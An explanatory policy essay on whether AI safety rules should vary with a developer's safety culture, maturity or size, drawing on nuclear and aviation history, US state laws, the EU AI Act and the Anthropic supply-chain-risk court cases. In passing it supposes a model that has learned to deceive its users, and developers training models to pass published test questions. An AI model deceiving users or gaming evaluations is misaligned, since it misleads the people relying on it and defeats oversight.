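# Whether AI safety policies should vary with a developer's organisational culture and maturity

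## What differs between AI developers, and what a safety policy can vary

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) differ in size, in how established their safety practices are, and in how their staff and leaders treat risk. Governments that write rules against severe harm from AI must therefore choose whether to give every developer the same duties or to vary the duties, and the checks on them, by company. The choice matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of frontier developers in the United States at between five and ten.

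Several of these companies have published a safety framework, a document that states which severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the frameworks have much in common but differ in their danger thresholds, how often the companies test, and what the companies promise to do if a test goes badly. Some promise to delete a dangerous model, while others promise only to pause development.

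Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, train equally capable models, either of which could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. Alder's safety process has already worked under pressure. When its testers once found a dangerous ability late in development, managers delayed the release until engineers had dealt with it. At Birch, a few engineers try some alarming prompts in the week before launch, and nobody is sure who decides what to do if they find anything. An attack on the hospital does the same damage whichever model the attacker used, which is a reason to impose the same legal duties on both companies. But Birch is more likely to release a model with a dangerous ability by accident, so an inspector with time to examine only one company would probably choose Birch.

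### Culture, maturity and size

Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined the term "safety culture" in their first report on the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. They defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the traits and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority and ensure that each safety issue gets the attention it deserves.

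When the IAEA's experts reviewed the Chernobyl accident again in 1992, they blamed a deficient safety culture in the design and regulatory bodies as well as at the plant. They had learned that three years before the accident, staff at a sister plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could under some conditions raise its power first. The chief design engineer told the other plants and said that design changes would follow, but made none. In 1986 the operators at Chernobyl could not reach the power level that their test procedure prescribed, and they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping. Soviet regulations already contained many of the right requirements, but nobody enforced them. A Soviet commission cited psychological studies that found Chernobyl's staff no better or worse than staff elsewhere.

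Outside the nuclear industry, safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how people in an organisation treat risk when no rule or inspector forces them. Safety maturity is how far an organisation has established, funded, followed and corrected its safety practices, rather than just writing them down or improvising. A start-up with forty careful people may have a good culture but hardly any process, while a large manufacturer may have a thick manual and a workforce that has learned not to report bad news. The IAEA's experts expected every organisation that read their account of a good culture to reply, "But this is what we do already", and they warned that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically.

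A developer's size, whether measured by staff, revenue or spending on computing power, is much easier to observe than its culture or maturity, but it is a poor guide to either. The standard example of a large company that went wrong is Boeing, which had no shortage of engineers or procedures. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

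The evidence on AI developers is thinner, but it points the same way. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% for a practice it did not mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 90% for one that appeared complete and mature. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind at 20% and Microsoft and Amazon at 18% each. That result deserves some caution because SaferAI, the organisation behind the scoring, had helped to write G42's framework. The two highest scorers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also much smaller than Google, Microsoft or Amazon. But two start-ups, Magic (11%) and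 Cohere (8%), scored below all three of those larger companies.

These scores cover only documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on broader evidence, including benchmark results and survey answers. Anthropic came first with only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), while xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, although the company has enough money to train frontier models. Meta's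 whistleblowing policy seems more mature than its culture. The reviewers found the policy reasonable, but the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

These comparisons all rest on documents, surveys and outsiders' judgement. Few people have inspected an AI company as an organisation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the rarity of organisational safety audits as an open problem in the field, even though weak risk management contributes to most safety failures.

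### Four things a policy can vary

Tailoring means making a developer's duties, or the checks on that developer, depend on features of the organisation. A policy can do this at four points, and it can treat all developers the same at one point while tailoring at another.

| What can vary | Same treatment for Alder and Birch | Treatment tailored to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the policy applies | Both fall under the law, because both trained a model this capable | Only a company above a certain size falls under the law |
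| What it demands | Both must test for the same dangerous abilities before release | Birch must also hire outside testers |
| How closely someone checks | An inspector visits each company once a year | The inspector visits Birch every month |
| What follows a breach | The same breach brings the same fine | Alder gets a warning for a first lapse, and Birch, after several, gets a fine |

Existing regulation already separates these points. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe the American rules on chemical accidents that followed the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. The rules cover firms in any industry that use more than a specified amount of a listed chemical. American meat plants face a quite detailed requirement to have a food-safety plan with certain elements, but they don't need advance approval for it. Inspectors can check afterwards by reading the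 plan and the plant's records and taking their own samples.

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, combines a uniform penalty with a demand that varies. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The maximum is the same for every company that the law covers, while the promises behind it are largely the ones each company chose to make. (What would count as a violation, they add, is still legally unclear.)

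Much of the disagreement over tailoring comes from mixing up these four points. People who insist that the law must treat all developers alike usually have its demands in mind, while those who want oversight to follow a company's record are more often thinking about inspections and penalties. A single statute can satisfy both. The opposite confusion occurs when people use "lighter treatment" to mean both an exemption and less frequent inspections. An exemption would remove Birch's duties, whereas with less frequent inspections Birch would keep them, and a court could still hold it to them after an accident.

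### Organisation, model and use

Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish three targets for AI regulation: the organisation, the model and the use. Whether a policy applies can depend on the model or its use rather than on the company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a rule aimed at models is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough proxy for capability. Their example of a rule aimed at uses is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required developers, distributors and all but the smallest business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance and the like. They prefer rules triggered by a feature of the organisation, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

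Only the last of these is tailoring in the sense used here. Alder and Birch have equally capable models, so a rule based only on capability treats them alike, and so does a rule about AI in hospitals if both sell to hospitals. A rule based on features of the organisation might separate them, but only if it uses the right feature. For example, a threshold for research spending would not separate two companies that each spend a billion dollars a year, however differently they treat risk.

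Some of the danger comes from the developer rather than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly and loses it to a foreign adversary, one that fails to vet new staff and suffers sabotage, and one that quietly abolishes an internal safeguard. Testing the model would not reveal any of these failures. Differences between models and differences between developers also overlap in practice. A late amendment to SB 1047 limited the bill to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and a threshold like that sorts companies by wealth as well as models by capability.

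Ball and Ramakrishnan argue about which companies a law should cover but leave open how strict its requirements should be. Their proposal could therefore accompany a light duty to publish information or a heavy duty to prove safety.

### Three kinds of rule

A policy can set requirements for an organisation's planning, its actions, or the results of those actions. Coglianese and Lazer derive these three basic forms from the stages of its work at which a regulator can intervene.

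A rule that intervenes at the acting stage prescribes safeguards, which means the regulator decides what the company must do or install. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives an example from the European Union's AI Act, which sets a mandatory standard for the statistical properties of the data that developers may use to train certain AI tools. Licensing, which requires a company to get permission before it can offer a product, can also count as prescription, according to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

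A regulator can instead require an outcome and let the company decide how to achieve it. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose this for high-risk AI in *Affirmative safety* (2024). The regulator would set a maximum acceptable level for each kind of risk, and the developer would have to present evidence that its activities stay below it. For a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, their illustrative limit is 1 in 100,000. The limits would be the same for every developer, but the evidence could include the company's safety culture and other information about the company, along with tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings.

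The remaining form, management-based regulation, applies at the planning stage. The company must make and follow its own plan for managing risk, but the regulator does not prescribe particular safeguards. A meat plant in the United States, for example, must identify what could contaminate the food at each stage of processing and where it can control those hazards. It sets its own limit for each control point, chooses its equipment, monitors the points, corrects any failures and keeps records. Coglianese and Crum compare this approach to a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects people only if someone holds the other end. They recommend management-based regulation for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed prescriptions.

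The three forms affect Alder and Birch differently even when the wording of the law is identical. Under a prescribed safeguard, both companies install the same lock. Under a required outcome, both face the same limit, but Alder can probably produce much of the evidence already, while Birch has to build a testing programme first. Under a management-based rule, each company has its own duties because it writes its own plan. The quality of those plans depends heavily on how seriously people take them. Kroll and colleagues describe documentation as a necessary part of safety work that can become a formality, with people filling in forms afterwards just to meet a requirement.

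### Four views and three questions

There are four competing views on how far policy should adapt to the developer. Supporters of a single standard want a common minimum of duties for every developer of comparably dangerous systems, whatever its size, culture or record. Others would sort developers into tiers by revenue, spending or computing power, and give larger companies heavier duties. Advocates of management-based regulation would have each developer write its own safety plan and be held accountable for following it. Supporters of responsive regulation would begin with persuasion, then make enforcement stricter or milder depending on how each company behaves.

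Three questions of fact divide them. The first is whether outsiders can measure a company's safety culture or maturity well enough to attach legal consequences to the result. Oversight by conduct depends heavily on this, since an inspector who cannot tell Alder from Birch has no basis for treating them differently. A revenue threshold needs no such measurement. The second is what happened in other industries when regulators varied their oversight from company to company, particularly whether the companies that got lighter checks stayed safe. The third is whether AI companies with a good reputation for safety have behaved better than the rest.

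## The case for one standard for every developer

Supporters of a single standard argue that developers whose models are equally dangerous should run the same tests, guard their models equally well and meet the same conditions before release. They reason that if someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients have had no dealings with the developer, and its good intentions do not protect them. Under a single standard, the requirements can still vary with the model. A developer whose model is useless to a hacker needs no safeguards against hacking, however careless its staff are.

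On this view, Alder's good record does not justify lighter duties, partly because the record describes past models and past managers. Alder might replace its chief executive or run short of money before its next release, and if the law had already relaxed its duties, restoring them would be slow.

A fixed rule also has practical advantages. Alder's engineers can read it before they spend a billion dollars on training, so they know what they will have to show at the end. Birch's lawyers cannot persuade an inspector to grant an exception because the company means well. A court can decide whether a company broke the rule without first assessing the company's culture or maturity.

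### Rules that do not rely on goodwill

The AI Now Institute stated this outlook bluntly in *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), which it released with two other American campaign groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. As Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, the name comes from computer security, where a zero-trust network trusts nobody by default and keeps checking every user.

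The three groups reject "blind trust" in the benevolence of AI companies. They point out that industry leaders called for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, and that companies cut their AI ethics teams and ignored warnings from their own staff. They want bright-line rules, rules so clear that anyone can tell when a company has broken them. They would also make each company prove, at every stage of a system's life, that the system is not harmful. They distrust schemes that rely mainly on audits, especially when the company audits itself or pays the auditor.

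Their main comparison is with new drugs in the United States. A drug company tests a compound on animals, asks the Food and Drug Administration for permission to try it on people, and takes it through three phases of clinical trials before applying to sell it. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval. The groups do not call for an AI version of the agency, because AI rules would have to change much faster, but they also want the evidence to come before the release.

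The proposal is less uniform than its name suggests. The groups accept that a tool for detecting disease, a system for screening job applicants and a general-purpose language model need very different tests. They describe their core protections as "the floor, not the ceiling", and would let regulators demand further tests or changes before approving a particular system. That power restores some discretion, because regulators will probably be quicker to demand extra tests from Birch than from Alder.

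The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has made a similar argument about frontier models. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in 2026, states that all three leading developers had weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the previous two years, and that no outside standard stopped them from doing so. ARI wants the government to set mandatory standards, with developers advising but not deciding. It also wants tests before release and a clear procedure for stopping a deployment.

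One weakness of bright lines is that companies can stop just short of them. A rule that begins at 10^26 computing operations gives Birch a reason to train with slightly fewer. If the regulator publishes its test questions in advance, Birch can train the model to pass them. A company may find a fixed rule hard to dispute but fairly easy to work around, so whoever writes the rule has to keep revising it.

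### When the first breach is the disaster

Under responsive regulation, an inspector who finds a problem gives advice, then a warning, and turns to fines or closure only if the company does not respond. This sequence is called the enforcement pyramid. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, report the objection that the pyramid may not suit potentially catastrophic risks, where a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels.

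But escalation depends on learning from breaches. Suppose Birch publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, after hardly any testing, and the model turns out to be good at attacking hospitals. Nobody can recall the model because anyone can now keep a copy, though a warning letter may improve Birch's next release.

Escalation could still work if smaller breaches came first and the regulator noticed them, but those are big assumptions. Baldwin and Black describe sea fishing in England, where inspectors could check only a very small proportion of boats and landings. The quota system relied heavily on crews to report their own catches, which they under-reported extensively. An AI regulator that learns about safety tests mainly from the developers who ran them could have much the same problem.

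This objection applies only to duties whose breach could itself be disastrous, such as testing a model before release or protecting it from theft. If Birch files a report two weeks late, the regulator can safely begin with a phone call. Baldwin and Black also note the argument that regulators should try persuasion first wherever possible, because companies comply more willingly with a regulator they think is fair.

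The objection also doesn't strictly require equal treatment. A regulator could start at the top of the pyramid with Birch and at the bottom with Alder. But it would have to be right about Alder, and it might discover a mistake only when the disaster happened.

### The arithmetic of ten developers

Suppose there are ten frontier developers, the top of Ball and Ramakrishnan's range for the United States. Nine resemble Alder, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The tenth, Birch, has a 5% chance. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (0.999^9 × 0.95), or about 5.9%.

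| What changes | Risk at each of the nine | Risk at Birch | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 5% | 5.9% |
| The nine halve their risk | 0.05% | 5% | 5.4% |
| Birch halves its risk | 0.1% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| All ten halve their risk | 0.05% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Birch matches the other nine | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Improving the nine careful companies would reduce risk much less than improving Birch, the careless one. Even if the nine became perfectly safe, a 5% risk would remain. A rule that brought Birch up to the others' current level would cut the total risk to 1.0%. This is a strong argument for a minimum standard that Birch has to meet. It is also an argument for inspecting Birch more often than the others.

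But the extra inspections cannot replace the minimum. Suppose the regulator halves Birch's risk but demands less of the other nine, and their standards fall. Once the risk at each of the nine reaches about 0.39%, the whole benefit is lost.

The regulator also has to pick the right company. If Birch presents itself well and the inspectors spend their time at one of the nine careful companies instead, halving that company's risk lowers the total only from 5.85% to 5.80%. A common minimum applies to Birch even if the regulator hasn't identified it as the risky one.

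Independence is a doubtful assumption, because developers copy one another's methods and may share blind spots, but it has very little effect on the result here. However the risks are related, the chance of at least one catastrophe must lie between the largest single risk (5%) and the sum of all ten (5.9%). If Birch halves its risk, the range becomes 2.5% to 3.4%. The assumption that one developer is far worse than the rest matters much more. If all ten were about equally risky, there would be no reason to single one out.

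### Official discretion and the Anthropic designations

Another argument for a single standard is that an agency allowed to treat companies differently according to how much it trusts them could use that power against a company that has annoyed the government. The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is some evidence for this worry.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to permit all lawful uses instead.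 Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke a law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designations followed in March, under two statutes.

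The California court ruled on one of them on August 27. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had violated the statute. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum. Its lawyers had since conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, leaving only the claim that the department could not trust Anthropic after its criticism in the press. The memorandum called Anthropic a hostile party, but two days after its date the same official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

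The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on September 25, 2026. The statute in the California case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges stressed that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why.

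The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority in Washington concluded the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

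The Washington designation remains in force while the litigation continues. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, called a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

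This was a dispute about purchasing, which limits what it can show about safety regulation. The government was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions, and a customer can drop a supplier for reasons that would be improper in a regulator. Even the California court said the department was free to choose its vendors. An article in Lawfare lists ordinary ways to drop a vendor, such as ending a contract early or declining to renew it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that the military faces real uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Neither designation was based on how well Anthropic tests its models, so the case is poor evidence that a safety agency would abuse a power to inspect some developers more often.

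The department's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence about vague powers. The department had vetted and praised Anthropic while the same two restrictions were in place, and it identified no supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. OpenAI says its own contracts with the department exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That looks like unequal treatment of similar conduct, although the contracts' wording and enforcement may differ.

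Another episode came closer to safety regulation. ARI reports that in June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants written rules instead, so that the consequences of a breach do not depend on "political whims".

A single standard would reduce this danger but not remove it, because an agency would still choose whom to investigate first. The wording of the two statutes also mattered a great deal in the Anthropic cases. Narrow legal grounds, written reasons and a quick appeal can protect a company even where the law lets officials treat it differently from its rivals.

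### Equal rules with unequal effects

The same rule burdens some companies more than others. If every developer must pay outside testers for three months, Alder will hardly notice the bill, while a smaller company may have to delay its only product. Supporters of a single standard can reply that skipping the tests shifts the risk to the hospital's patients. This reply is convincing when the models are equally dangerous and the tests reduce the danger, but it does not justify expensive requirements that add little safety. Even the AI Now Institute complains that audit-based regimes overburden small businesses. ARI wants the government to provide independent checks at first, because no private market for them exists yet. If taxpayers covered the cost, a small developer could undergo the same tests as Alder without having to pay for them.

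Compliance that exists only on paper is harder to deal with. Suppose the law requires a safety committee, independent of the product team, to approve every release. At Alder, which has thousands of staff, such a committee can hold up a launch. In a company of forty, the people who built the model also sit on the committee, so they approve the release after a ten-minute meeting, and the company obeys the law without gaining a safeguard.

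Lawmakers can avoid some of this by regulating the model instead of how the company is organised. For example, they could forbid release until outside testers have tried for a month to make the model help with a break-in and failed. A company cannot satisfy that rule just by signing a document. But model tests miss failures such as badly vetted staff, so the law also has to require something of the organisation. It could require the same outcome of every developer, for example that no employee can copy the model's weights alone. Inspectors would still have to check whether each company's arrangements work in daily practice, which will take much longer at some companies than at others.

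## The case for setting duties by size and resources

A government with few AI experts cannot watch every developer closely, but it can read a company's revenue or spending from its accounts. It could therefore put the heaviest duties on the largest companies and give small ones lighter duties or none. Supporters of this approach also argue that the largest companies build the most dangerous systems and that small ones can least afford lawyers and outside testers.

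Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in detail for a law aimed at large companies. Much of their case is objections to the alternatives, model-based thresholds and rules about uses.

### Problems with thresholds for models and uses

The usual threshold for a model is the computing power used to train it. This made most sense while bigger training runs were the main way to make models more capable. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. It does better on many tasks when it spends longer doing this, so part of its ability comes from computing power that a training threshold does not count. A far smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train but could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

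It is also hard to say what counts as training. Developers routinely restart failed runs, and they train models on text that other models have generated. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computing power used for failed runs, for generating that text, and for any learning a model does after its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could settle these questions, but they expect states to do so differently and some developers to choose whichever way of counting keeps them just below the threshold. California's SB 53 has since settled part of the problem by counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, though it does not mention failed runs or generated text.

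A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. Computing power gets cheaper, so a threshold that covers a handful of companies today may cover dozens of ordinary ones in a few years. The regulator's few experts would then spend much of their time on companies well behind the frontier.

Lawmakers could instead apply the law to any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. But a developer could then avoid being covered by not testing for that ability. The public relies largely on developers' own tests to find out what new models can do, so discouraging those tests could do harm. Dangerous abilities are also most likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

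A rule about uses puts the duty on people who can do little about the danger. If a model has learned to deceive its users, a hospital that buys it will probably not notice. Such rules can also apply very widely. Under HB 1709, the Texas bill, almost any step that materially affected a person's access to a job would have counted as a decision. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

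### What a rule about the company can cover

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its own processes fail, which is one reason American law regulates banks largely as companies. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's products, because its safety depends on how well the developer keeps watching for and responding to new attacks.

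Some dangers arise only from a combination of things inside one company. In one of their examples, a developer has a powerful model that can act on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge about biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass a safety test, but together they could be dangerous. Another developer might use its best model only to trade on the financial markets and never sell it. The risk would then depend partly on the staff, strategies and other software around the model.

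Regulating the company also avoids having to define when a model is new. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a duty to publish test results for every new model requires a definition of "new" that is neither absurdly strict nor easy to evade. A company-level rule could require regular reports on any dangerous ability the developer has found in any of its models, and a report on each major decision in between, whatever the developer calls it.

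Their sample law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They expect such a threshold to need less revision than one based on computing power, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

But most of these advantages come from what the law requires, not from which companies it exempts. A legislature could apply the law to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and regulate the whole company, including its security, staff vetting and internal use of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this mixed approach would bring many of the same benefits, and call it a possible intermediate step. The approach would still have the problems of counting computing power. Their argument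 for regulating whole companies is therefore much stronger than their argument for exempting small ones.

### Tiers in current laws and proposals

California, New York and Illinois have adopted versions of that mixture. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It puts stricter duties on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

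New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers later replaced much of the text with California's. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same two tiers as SB 53. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

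The European Union uses a lower threshold. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that the EU's AI Act binds companies that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that decline to sign it, such as Meta, must show that they have other adequate means of complying.

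ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a US federal law. The law would cover only developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

| Rule or proposal | Who is covered | What varies with size | What varies with the company's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Above $500 million in revenue, a developer must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and report on risks from internal use | Nothing specific: the maximum fine is $1 million for each violation |
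| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same revenue line and similar duties, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | The maximum fine rises from $1 million to $3 million after a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same revenue line and similar duties, plus registration from 2027 and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The maximum fine rises from $1 million to $3 million after a first violation |
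| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that train a model with at least 10^25 operations | Small companies may give less detail in their reports on models | Companies that do not sign the Code may get more requests for information |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | Companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI | Smaller companies are outside the law | Nothing specified |
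| ARI's proposal | Developers with a model of at least 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly training costs | Smaller companies are outside the law | Incidents and whistleblowers can prompt extra examinations, and findings can tighten reporting duties |

None of these rules gives a company lighter duties because it has a good safety culture. The EU's Code comes closest to regulating culture directly, but it requires the same things of every company that signs. Each must let staff challenge decisions about risk, give them channels for raising concerns and keep its risk managers independent. In Illinois, the auditor must assess a large developer's internal controls, including whether senior people have enough power to carry out the safety framework. The developer must publish a summary of the findings, but a bad audit does not by itself bring more frequent audits or new duties the following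 year.

In New York and Illinois, a company's record affects only the maximum fine. ARI's proposal goes further, because an incident or a whistleblower's report could lead the government to examine a developer outside the normal schedule. The minimum standard would still be the same for every developer the law covered.

The state laws treat smaller frontier developers more lightly than the table suggests. In all three states, a developer below the revenue line still has to publish basic information about each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the fines for breaking these duties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it. California does let staff responsible for safety sue a frontier developer of any size that retaliates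 against them for reporting a serious danger.

A company's tier can also depend on whether a law measures revenue or spending. Suppose Birch has raised billions from investors and spends $1.5 billion a year on developing models, but earns only $300 million. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, it would have the same duties as any other large developer. Under SB 53, it would have no duty to publish a safety framework, because its revenue is too low. In a young industry, where companies spend heavily long before they earn much, spending is probably the better measure of what a developer can build.

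The states also count revenue from the previous calendar year, which can delay a company's move to a higher tier. If Birch's revenue jumped to $2 billion in 2027, Birch would stay in the lower tier until January 2028 and might release several new models before then. The sample law partly avoids this delay by also counting planned spending, but a regulator would then have to rely on the company's own plans or find a way to check them.

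### Fixed costs and barriers to entry

The economic argument for tiers begins with compliance costs that do not grow with the company. Suppose a safety law costs any developer $10 million a year for testers, lawyers and paperwork. Alder, with revenue of $10 billion, would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance. A start-up called Cedar, with revenue of $50 million, would spend 20%. If Cedar expected a profit of $8 million before these costs, it would do better to close, and some of its customers would probably move to Alder. A large company may therefore gain from an expensive rule that it complains about.

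This can harm the public as well as Cedar. With fewer competitors, Alder could charge more or take longer to improve its products. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold would avoid pushing the market towards fewer companies and would leave start-ups free to experiment, but they do not measure the effect. California's legislature gave a similar reason for SB 53, writing that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

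Exempting small companies makes most sense when the harm they can do is also small. A workshop with a hundredth of a factory's output might emit about a hundredth of the smoke, so a government that exempts a few workshops saves them a lot of paperwork and allows little extra pollution. Some harms from AI probably scale in a similar way. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the damage depends on how many people ask it about tax.

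An attacker needs only one copy of a model that can break into hospital computer systems, so the risk of catastrophe does not depend on sales in this way. For this kind of risk, exempting Cedar saves the same $10 million but might leave a large danger in place.

The cost argument is also weak for frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If Cedar can spend $500 million on a model, another $10 million for safety adds 2%, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market. A company that cannot afford the $10 million will usually train its models with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the state laws already exclude it. The argument will become stronger if computing power gets cheap enough for smaller companies to cross the threshold. ARI expects the number of developers covered by its proposed law to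 grow.

Some duties are also much cheaper than others. A duty to report serious incidents costs a company very little until it has one, so even a tiny developer can bear it. A yearly audit by people who understand frontier models will be expensive for anyone. Lawmakers who want to help small companies can remove or simplify the costly duties and keep the cheap ones. The EU's relief for small companies is fairly cautious, since it lets them write a less detailed report but still requires them to assess the risks and deal with them.

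Size limits can also save the regulator's time. The United States has so few frontier developers that a small team of experts could get to know each one well, but the team could not do the same for hundreds of start-ups. ARI wants a dedicated team to examine developers' safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Saving the regulator's time seems a better reason for tiers than the cost to companies, at least for now, but it mainly supports inspecting the largest developers more closely and does not justify exempting small ones from safety tests.

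### When a small developer has a dangerous model

All these rules rest on the assumption that dangerous models will come mainly from large companies. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature wrote that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

ARI points out that developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a model trained with less computing power may eventually match one of today's frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the early example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-sized o1 at mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. OpenAI is a large company, but nothing about the example suggests that only a large company could do this.

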